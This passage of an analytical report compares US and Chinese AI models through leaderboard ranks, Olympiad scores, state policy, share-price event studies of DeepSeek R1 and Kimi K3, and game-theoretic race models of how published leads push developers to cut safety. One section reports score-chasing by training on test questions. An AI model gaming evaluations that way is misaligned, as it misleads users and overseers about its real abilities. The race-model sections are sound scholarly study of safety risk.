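*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post, reported the result as a world first. In 2025 the best systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had scored 35 out of 42. Xiaohongshu said it received the problems only after the students had finished, let nobody help the model, and submitted the answers to the organisers for marking. This procedure is more rigorous than a company marking its own model on a public benchmark.

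The result is weaker evidence that China was ahead, because Huawei and Xiaohongshu were the first to announce their scores and other companies might have been slower. Deedy Das, a partner at the American investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and Moonshot. All four scored 42, the maximum, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Das ran this test privately, so it carries less weight than official marking. But if the scores are right, the Olympiad could no longer show which country had the better model, because several models from both countries had perfect scores.

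### Does Chinese policy aim at first place?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers mostly want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories and hospitals to schools and government offices. In the testimony, published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan argued that their goal was not artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. On this view, China is competing on efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in physical products such as robots, all at the same time.

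The "AI Plus" initiative supports Chan's view. The State Council's August 2025 guidelines for it call for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet these targets with models that never led a leaderboard. But its 2017 national AI strategy also set out steps towards becoming a "major AI innovation center in the world". That goal concerns the country's standing, so wide use may be the main aim but not the only one.

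Government funding fits Chan's argument less well. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that the state gives the most support to chips and much less direct help to model developers. The third phase of the national chip fund, announced in 2024, was worth 340 billion yuan. The main direct help for model developers was local government vouchers that covered 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of computing power. Shenzhen, the most generous city, capped its vouchers at a combined 500 million yuan a year across all companies.

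Spending on the chip fund doesn't show whether the government mainly wants a Chinese model at the top of Arena. A government with that aim could presumably have given developers more money directly. But developers also need chips more than almost anything else, so the fund would be a sensible long-term investment in reaching first place.

Chan also attributes China's priorities partly to a lack of computing power and capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average. Being outspent gives China good reason to compete on price and adoption. If Chinese companies had more chips and money, officials might become more interested in building the most capable model. The chip fund's talks with DeepSeek could be an early sign of such a shift.

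Officials have also warned against too much competition. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The next month an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the government would prevent disorderly competition in AI. These warnings were mainly about provinces wasting money on the same industries. They do not show that leaders objected to companies competing for rank, and state media readily reported the 260 new models at the Shanghai conference.

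Companies also compete on price. Moonshot's K3 cost 100 yuan per million tokens of output, compared with 6 yuan for DeepSeek V4 Pro. China Daily quoted a comment that K3's price broke with the industry's "long-running low-price competition". A high rank probably helped Moonshot charge nearly 17 times as much as DeepSeek, so competing for rank can be a way to escape a price war.

Rank and adoption can also support each other abroad. The analyst Paul Triolo told DW that the real competition was over whose AI technology developing countries adopt, and thought China had an advantage because of its lower costs and the digital infrastructure that firms like Huawei had already built. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries. A high rank may be most useful to Chinese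 leaders as advertising. News that a cheap Chinese model ranks near the best American ones makes it easier for a ministry to justify choosing it, even if its officials never look at Arena.

### Domestic leaderboards and score-chasing

China has its own leaderboards, and they have not always ranked Chinese models first. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, which American models still led in October 2025. SuperCLUE grew out of an earlier set of tests for Chinese-language understanding, and it is less clear who funds it. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked first on SuperCLUE in March 2025 and DeepSeek R1 second, MERICS reported, even though its tasks are in Chinese, which might be expected to favour local developers. R1 ranked sixth on Arena that month.

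HKU Business School in Hong Kong got a similar result when it ranked 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. American models dominated the Olympiad-level problems, ten months before the two Chinese companies announced their perfect scores. On problems that combined text with images, OpenAI's models led, but ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was among the best in the world.

These results make it harder to dismiss the Chinese leaderboards as propaganda. The leaderboards are also useful to customers in China. They can't easily use ChatGPT or Claude, so a bank in Shanghai, for example, needs to know which available Chinese model is best and how well it handles Chinese.

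Chinese researchers have criticised the pursuit of high scores much as Western ones have. The common term for it is *shuabang*, which means artificially pushing something up a chart and is also used for music and apps. In 2023, researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and their colleagues showed that training on test questions could make a small model outscore much larger ones, and urged developers to check their training data for test questions. OpenCompass and SuperCLUE have both used unpublished questions, which makes this kind of cheating harder. But Chinese companies that need customers or investors are as tempted to chase scores as American ones.

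## How investors respond to rankings and model releases

Share prices show within hours how investors respond to a new model. They reflect what investors expect particular companies to earn, which can differ from what people think of China or the United States. A successful Chinese model can even lower the share prices of Chinese companies, as Kimi K3 seems to have done in July 2026.

### Separating one share's fall from the market's

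Most shares rise and fall partly with the whole market. In an event study, economists estimate how closely a share normally follows the market, usually from several months of daily prices before the event. They use this link to predict the share's return on the day of the event, then subtract the prediction from the actual return. What remains is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

R is the share's actual return and R_m is the market's return. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share responds to the market, so a share with a beta of 2 typically moves 2 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. Alpha (α) is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move, and is usually close to zero.

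On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 per cent, while the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell 1.5 per cent. If Nvidia had a beta of 2, a plausible value for a volatile technology share, and an alpha of zero, its predicted return was 2 × −1.5 = −3.0 per cent. Its abnormal return was therefore −17.0 − (−3.0) = −14.0 per cent. Using a beta of 1.5 or 2.5 would change the abnormal return by only 0.75 percentage points.

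*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss that day at $589 billion, the largest one-day loss of value in stock market history. On the assumptions above, about $485 billion of it was abnormal. The true figure is probably higher, because Nvidia made up roughly 6.5 per cent of the S&P 500 and so caused about 1.1 percentage points of the index's 1.5 per cent fall. The other companies in the index fell only about 0.4 per cent on average. Using their returns as the benchmark would make Nvidia's abnormal return about −16 per cent.

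Economists then check whether chance could explain the remainder by comparing it with the share's usual unexplained daily movements. If these were typically 2.5 per cent, a fall of 14 per cent would be 5.6 times as large, and anything above about twice the usual size counts as statistically significant. Nvidia's fall on 27 January was therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation. But the test can't show which news caused it, and by that Monday investors had heard about DeepSeek's low training cost, its popular app and its high rank.

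### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 compared

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two best-known Chinese releases. The sample includes stock indexes, large American technology companies, Chinese AI developers, and futures contracts on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had not yet listed their shares. These contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and their prices may be less reliable than share prices.

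DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between the close on Friday 24 January and the close on Monday 27 January, after investors had seen how many people were using the model and what outside analysts thought of it. Investors reacted to K3 almost at once, so Taboga measured that response from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July. The figures are raw price changes, not abnormal returns.

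| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor index | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | n/a | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | n/a | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
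| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |
| MiniMax | n/a | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | n/a | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies had the heaviest losses. If Nvidia's beta is 2, its two-day abnormal return after K3 was only −1.6 per cent, which could easily be chance.

Taboga attributes the difference to what investors could infer about costs from each model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million R1 output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If a leading model could be that cheap to train and run, AI companies might need far fewer chips, which was bad news for Nvidia. K3 cost $15 per million tokens and tended to write long answers. Running the full Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437 with K3, 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

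K3 therefore gave investors little reason to think that AI had become much cheaper to produce. On Taboga's reading, they learned that one more credible supplier was offering near-frontier models at roughly the existing price. The added competition mattered most to companies that depended on selling similar models, such as Z.ai and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent were less exposed because they can sell their models through their large existing businesses, as were OpenAI and Anthropic because many of their customers would find it inconvenient to switch.

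This explanation fits the figures well, but so does another. Alibaba and Tencent were also investors in Moonshot, as Gordon noted in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026), so K3's success made their stakes more valuable. The rise in Xiaomi's shares is better evidence for Taboga's explanation, because Gordon didn't name Xiaomi among Moonshot's backers.

The losses at the American developers are uncertain. The market analyst Tony Sycamore estimated that K3 had reduced the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). If each had lost 5 per cent, they would need to have been worth more than $6 trillion together. Sycamore's estimate is hard to reconcile with the futures prices, although it may cover a different period.

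Taboga advises investors to look less at leaderboards, which change every few weeks, and more at factors such as customer relationships and computing capacity. That is sensible advice about long-term profits, but a high rank may help make a new supplier credible, especially in the first days after a release, when few customers have tried the model.

### Companies that could use a cheap model

A cheap open model threatens companies that sell AI but should help companies that buy it. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tested this on American companies after DeepSeek released R1. Zhao classed 733 companies as likely users of generative AI because someone had mentioned it on their quarterly investor calls in 2023 or 2024. From 21 to 28 January 2025, these companies' abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than those of otherwise similar companies, a gain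 worth roughly $200 billion that lasted at least a month.

The gain was larger for small and young companies, which supports the idea that cost had been holding them back. It was also larger in industries where companies have more reason to keep data private, since a company can run an open model on its own computers. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6 per cent. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found significant losses among American semiconductor companies.

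Zhao's period begins on the day President Trump announced the Stargate plan, which could also have lifted the shares of companies interested in AI. But the result still held when Zhao looked only at 24 to 28 January. Zhao also repeated the test with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI and found no difference, so a general effect of Trump's first week in office is unlikely to explain the result.

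The evidence for gains in China is mixed. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, studied 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China. Their abnormal returns averaged 5.9 per cent from the release date through the tenth trading day after it. The average was 15.1 per cent for the 38 companies that supply computing power and 4.9 per cent for the 99 that apply AI in fields such as education and health care.

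Li calculated those figures using the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, as the market benchmark. With the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, the overall gain shrank to 1.1 per cent and became a loss of 4.2 per cent by the twentieth day. Li considers the main finding robust, but much of the apparent gain evidently reflects a wider rise in the shares of smaller companies. Li also counted each company once for every day of the period, which turned 152 companies into 1,672 observations and made the results look more certain than they are.

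Zhao found a stronger effect among likely users in China than among those in the United States. The Chinese result compares Chinese companies with one another, so it is less sensitive to the choice of index. Some of these companies soon had practical reasons for optimism. Of the 922 that replied when Zhao asked about DeepSeek on investor websites from March 2025, about 23 per cent said they were already using it and another 32 per cent planned to.

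These studies of R1 all examine one unusual week or month. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) covers many releases between January 2024 and April 2026. It uses OpenRouter data to identify companies whose shares tend to do well when AI use grows quickly. In the five days around a release by a frontier developer, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. After adjustments for other common influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant.

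The response to other developers' releases was smaller, so investors seem to distinguish between important and less important models. But Borri and colleagues grouped the releases by developer, not by leaderboard rank. To separate the effect of a rank from that of a release, researchers would need to study days when ranks changed without a new model, as when Arena revised its Agent board in October 2026. Share price moves at AI companies on such days would be much better evidence that investors care about the ranking itself.

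### Were investors betting on China?

Share prices in January 2025 gave only limited support to the idea that investors treated a high-ranking Chinese model as a victory for China, which would have meant Chinese AI shares rising and American ones falling. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi rose while Nvidia fell, but Meta and Amazon also rose, as did many American companies that could use DeepSeek's model.

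Share price movements in July 2026 fit the theory much worse. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had made the best Chinese open-weight model before K3, and its shares fell 28.5 per cent on 17 July alone. The stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan fell more than 6 per cent that day, and Japan's fell 4 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). All three have large companies that supply the chip industry, though none is a contestant in the US–China race.

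On Monday 20 July, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4 per cent in Shanghai, on hopes that competition between developers would increase spending on chips. Z.ai's shares fell another 19.6 per cent. Expectations about each company's customers can explain both moves, whereas national success could explain only SMIC's rise.

However, share prices leave out the main winner, Moonshot, which was not publicly traded when K3 came out. Investors may have thought that Chinese AI as a whole had gained but that Z.ai would get a smaller part of it. The figures therefore suggest that investors did not simply buy every Chinese AI company, but they can't show whether investors became more optimistic about China.

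### Other reasons for the fall in July

Chip shares were already falling before K3. The American memory-chip maker Micron had lost 30 per cent since late June, and Taiwan's TSMC fell 7 per cent on 17 July despite having just reported a 77 per cent rise in quarterly operating profit. Renewed American attacks on Iran had also pushed up oil prices and revived fears of inflation. Taboga warns that K3's effect could even have been larger than the falls, because some of the other news might have raised prices.

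Z.ai also had problems of its own. Investors who had bought large stakes before its stock market debut became free to sell them on 7 July, when the share price was already more than 45 per cent below its June peak, according to 金融界's *刚刚，智谱股价跌近28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (2026). The company finished selling new shares at HK$1,588 each on 13 July, and four days later they were worth HK$1,107.

The timing also shows that, unless word of K3 leaked early, its release can't explain all of the 35.1 per cent fall in Z.ai's shares that Taboga reports. If the shares lost 28.5 per cent on 17 July, they must have lost about 9 per cent the day before. According to 张 (2026), in *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索*, Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July in China, after Hong Kong trading on 16 July had ended.

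Still, Z.ai's fall on 17 July was much larger than the day's general losses. If Hong Kong shares had dropped 3 per cent and Z.ai had a beta of 2, the market would explain only 6 percentage points of the fall. Chinese commentators also cited K3's Arena rank in explaining the fall. 张 argued that a new "number one" could now appear at any time, so investors would no longer pay extra for a company with only a few weeks' lead.

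Z.ai's shares had moved sharply after other news that summer. On 15 June they rose at least 37 per cent during trading after reports of US export controls on Anthropic's best models, according to 钛媒体's *大模型港股走强，智谱一度涨超40%*. A week later they rose as much as 42 per cent in a morning. By then GLM-5.2 was second to Claude Fable 5 on Arena's front-end coding board, as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). On 6 July the shares fell as much as 16.2 per cent after Tencent released its Hy3 model, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型公司智谱股价跌幅一度扩大至16.2%* (2026).

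This share is so volatile that a large move on the day of a ranking is weak evidence that the ranking caused it. But the falls after both Hy3 and K3 support Taboga's view that a strong new Chinese model is bad news for existing Chinese developers.

### Did the losses last?

Nvidia recovered from the DeepSeek shock and became the world's most valuable company. It briefly lost that position to Apple on 17 July 2026, but its shares were down only 1.2 per cent that afternoon.

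Z.ai's shares recovered part of their loss within days. On 21 July they rose 37 per cent to HK$1,219, after news that the company had built a very large data centre with only Chinese chips (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). This was above their closing price on 17 July but still well below the HK$1,548 of 16 July.

The recovery did not last either. By early October the shares had fallen as low as HK$594, about 80 per cent below their June peak, and then risen to around HK$720, according to 金融界's *暴跌80%后迎来8%大反弹！智谱较6月高点万亿市值已蒸发，高盛近期大喊翻倍，三大压力要当心* (2026). K3 may have contributed to this longer decline, but an event study could not isolate its effect because so much else happened in those months.

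### From share prices to data centres

A fall in share prices matters more to AI development if it leads companies to build less, but the large American companies did not cut back after R1. In early February 2025, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects that year, and Amazon about $100 billion, much of it on data centres for AI. Investors who had sold Nvidia's shares because they expected lower demand for chips were wrong. The company's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

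Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending on it rises. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share from the four leading American developers' closed models fell from 64 to 23 per cent, but use of those models still grew nearly 40-fold.

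Taboga also writes that demand for chips did not fall after K3. The Nvidia figures end before K3 came out, so they can't confirm this, but Moonshot's shortage of computing power is consistent with it.

### Money for Chinese developers

Z.ai's sale of new shares shows how stock market enthusiasm can fund AI development. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 a share and raised about HK$4.9 billion after costs. It had spent nearly all of this by the end of June. In July it sold 19.78 million new shares and raised about HK$31.4 billion for research, computing power and expansion. At the January price, those shares would have raised HK$2.3 billion.

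GLM-5.2's release and high rank probably helped raise Zhipu AI's share price, as did the news about Anthropic. But investors were also keen on AI companies that model leaderboards don't rank. The chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX set out to raise HK$7.1 billion at the same time (Cao, *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements*, 2026).

Within days of K3's release, news outlets reported that Moonshot wanted to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, roughly 100 times its annual recurring revenue in June. By October it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion. Both valuations are reported targets and do not show what investors finally paid. The publicity from K3's first place must have helped, but Moonshot could also show investors that it had more customers than it could serve.

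DeepSeek's funding is harder to connect with a ranking. By 17 July the company had completed its first outside funding round, worth 51 billion yuan, and was preparing to list in 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *智谱股价单日暴跌28.5% 市值蒸发超2000亿港元* (2026). Its talks with China's state chip fund began at least two months before Moonshot released K3, so they can't have been a response to Moonshot's success. Taboga cautions against treating state support for developers as evidence that a model's low price is simply a subsidy.

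### Arena's value and bets on first place

Some investors' money depends directly on rankings because they have backed Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. Investors valued it at about $600 million that May and $1.7 billion in January 2026. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, who had compared R1 with Sputnik. Because Arena's customers include companies it ranks, its value also depends on public trust that it doesn't favor them.

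Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi also let people bet on which company will top an Arena leaderboard on a given date. These bets pay out based on the published ranking, so a negligible lead can decide who wins. They also give people with no connection to an AI company a financial reason to cast dishonest votes.

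## What race models say about publishing who is ahead

A company that sees a rival close behind may cut back on safety work to stay ahead. Economists and political scientists have studied this danger with mathematical models. These models can show what follows from their assumptions, but not how often real companies behave that way.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s. The fastest team wins and uses its AI, which works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

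A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, while if e is 1, it sees a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a level below s − Δ. Its AI would then work safely with a probability just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about that much to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will therefore cut its own safety to overtake only if

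s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can prevent this by keeping its safety level at Δ/e, and going any lower would only make a disaster more likely. The most it can afford is therefore

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, if the leader is ahead by 0.3, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the leader's safety and increases the chance of disaster from 40 to 70 per cent.

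| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

Nobody knows how to measure Δ or e for a real company, so these percentages show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts.

The number of teams also matters, because the top two are usually closer in capability when more teams compete. If e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

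### How a ranking could change the race

A leaderboard can change what two companies believe about the gap between them without changing the gap itself. Suppose both thought the leader was ahead by 0.3, then concluded from a new ranking that the lead was only 0.1. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If the ranking instead showed a larger lead than they expected, the leader's safety level would rise.

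National prestige could matter by raising e, which depends on how a team values three outcomes:

e = (own safe win − rival's safe win) / (own safe win − disaster)

Suppose e is 0.5 and prestige raises the value of a team's own safe win from 1 to 1.25. The top of the fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the bottom from 1 to 1.25, so e becomes 0.6. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

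But first place on Arena is a much smaller prize than the one in the model, and it may last only a few weeks. It would probably raise e only slightly unless officials took it as a sign of who would win something more important.

### Why more knowledge can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared public information with two other situations. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

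| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest when neither team knows who is ahead, because each then thinks it has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve that chance only slightly, and would add risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk.

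In the race in the first row of the table, publishing both teams' capabilities increases the danger when the teams are close in capability and reduces it when they are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8 and each team knows only its own, the leader assumes its rival is probably much weaker and chooses a safety level of 0.95. When both capabilities are public, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1. But if the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, publishing them raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.8.

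In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the state of ignorance, because nobody knew which approach would work. AI companies now know a great deal about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the other two columns.

Publishing results can also affect how hard contestants work. In *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), each additional disclosure raises total effort because early movers work harder to discourage the others. More effort would speed up AI development, but its effect on safety would depend on how much of it went into precautions.

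### When disclosure helps

In the model above, the fastest team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B)))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety level, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. The formula has the same form as Arena's. If A's k is 0.1 higher, A wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 99 per cent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the Δ/e formula.

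Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m), because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. In one example with enmity of 0.9, publishing capabilities made the race riskier than keeping them private only when m was above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. When luck mattered more, publication made the race safer, because two well-matched states had little to gain from cutting corners and became more careful. When capabilities were private, a weak state knew only that it was weak and kept taking risks.

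Disclosure is therefore most likely to help when the gap is large or the outcome is still very uncertain. It is most dangerous when hostile rivals are close and a small lead is likely to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most in early research and least when a new technology improves on an existing one. AI development has features of both, because companies can be fairly confident that more computing power will improve their systems, but nobody knows exactly how to build the very powerful AI that the race models are about.

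Governments' beliefs about decisiveness also matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may increase risk. Headlines that announce a new AI leader every few weeks could add to that hype.

The paper's historical examples fit the theory, but a few selected cases can't test it. Sputnik's launch revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

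### More than one winner

AI companies keep competing after one of them takes first place. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the competition between the United States and China is not a race. If a company can still earn good money in second place, it has less to gain from overtaking. This amounts to lower enmity (e) than in a race with a single prize, though enmity still reduces safety.

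Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience, although a first-mover advantage can still lead to premature releases.

If several companies release powerful systems, more than one of them can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk in their model, the race became more dangerous, because each state got only part of the benefit of its own caution. The gap between first and second place is then a poor guide to the danger, since a careless company in tenth place also adds to the risk.

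Whether close races are the most dangerous also depends on the model. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in the same model, a larger gap increases the risk if enmity is high. This is plausible if a hostile state that is far behind sees a gamble as its only chance.

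### Precautions that don't cause delay

Some safety work helps a company compete. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which make models behave as intended. A bank, for example, is more likely to buy a model that follows instructions reliably.

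If precautions slow a team by only half as much as the Δ/e formula assumes, the leader's safety level doubles. With a lead (Δ) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 1, it would be 0.6 instead of 0.3. A close race still puts pressure on teams to cut precautions that take time and don't attract customers, such as a long test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Inaccurate and selective information

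Rankings are noisy and leave out models that companies keep private. Even a wrong ranking can affect companies' safety decisions if they believe it. For example, an inflated score for a Chinese model could frighten an American company that was actually far ahead.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented a dangerous race.

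Companies also choose what to reveal. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) finds that a firm gains from announcing a breakthrough only if research is costly and its rival hasn't already announced one. Presumably the firm hopes its rival will give up.

A company can reveal progress without publishing a score. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has found a dangerous ability in its model. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but it also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory is advanced. Suppose the benefit to the rival of speeding up is 10 if the laboratory is advanced and 2 if it isn't, and the drawbacks, including the added risk of an accident, amount to 6. The rival should then speed up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 50 per cent likely to be advanced.

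In Ding's model, a public safety warning can reveal a laboratory's progress and prompt rivals to speed up. Laboratories that are well ahead but could still be caught have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. If a lead is too large to overcome, news of it discourages rivals instead. Adding a confidential channel for warnings can make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. Abolishing leaderboards would not hide who was ahead, because companies would still learn about one another from product launches and safety warnings.

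### Adding a regulator

Armstrong and colleagues leave out regulation, but a minimum safety level is easy to add to their model. Suppose the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1. Without regulation, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1 without risking being overtaken. If a regulator makes both teams keep theirs at 0.5 or above, the leader can go up to 0.6, because the second team can no longer cut safety far enough to overtake. The chance of disaster falls from 90 to 40 per cent.

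If the rule covers only the leader, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.4. This supports the complaint that rules for American companies alone could make them lose first place. But the chance of disaster is only slightly above 60 per cent, compared with 90 per cent without any rule. A narrow gap is dangerous in the original model partly because nothing stops either team from cutting its precautions.

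Other policies change what firms gain from racing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can all help in some circumstances.

Countries could also agree to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that a pause can be in each country's own interest if losing control of AI would do enough harm. A worse disaster increases the denominator in the formula for e, so enmity falls. They still find that racing is most likely when the two countries are nearly level. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their finding about close races makes that goal look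 harder to reach.

### Repeated decisions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once. Real companies can watch one another and change course, which makes information more useful. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop developing a dangerous technology at any time. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if the other does. Both stop by a predictable point if each can see immediately when the other stops, but they may continue until disaster is certain if that information arrives too slowly.

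Rewards for being ahead still increase the risk of disaster. In one example, competition can push the technology forward until the rate of disaster reaches β + γ/2, where β measures how much a firm gains from better technology and γ measures how strongly its market share depends on being ahead. Prestige for the leader would act like a higher γ.

However, faster news doesn't always help. If the firms only partly trust each other, it can tempt each one to wait for the other to stop first.

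In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to maintain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Leaderboards help little, since they mostly show models that are already released or about to be. An inspector with access to a company's unreleased models would help much more. Knowing how far apart they are could also help countries negotiate. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the country that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the deal holds depends partly on the size of the gap between them.

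Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied repeated races experimentally in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but increased their own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent.

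The researchers then looked for other patterns in the choices of the 338 participants. People were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker. In the most detailed analyses, its statistical significance depended on whether the researchers accounted for each player's first choice. The experiment varied only the size of the risk, so it can't show whether players would have been more careful if they hadn't known who was ahead.

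## Whether competition for rank has sped up risky releases

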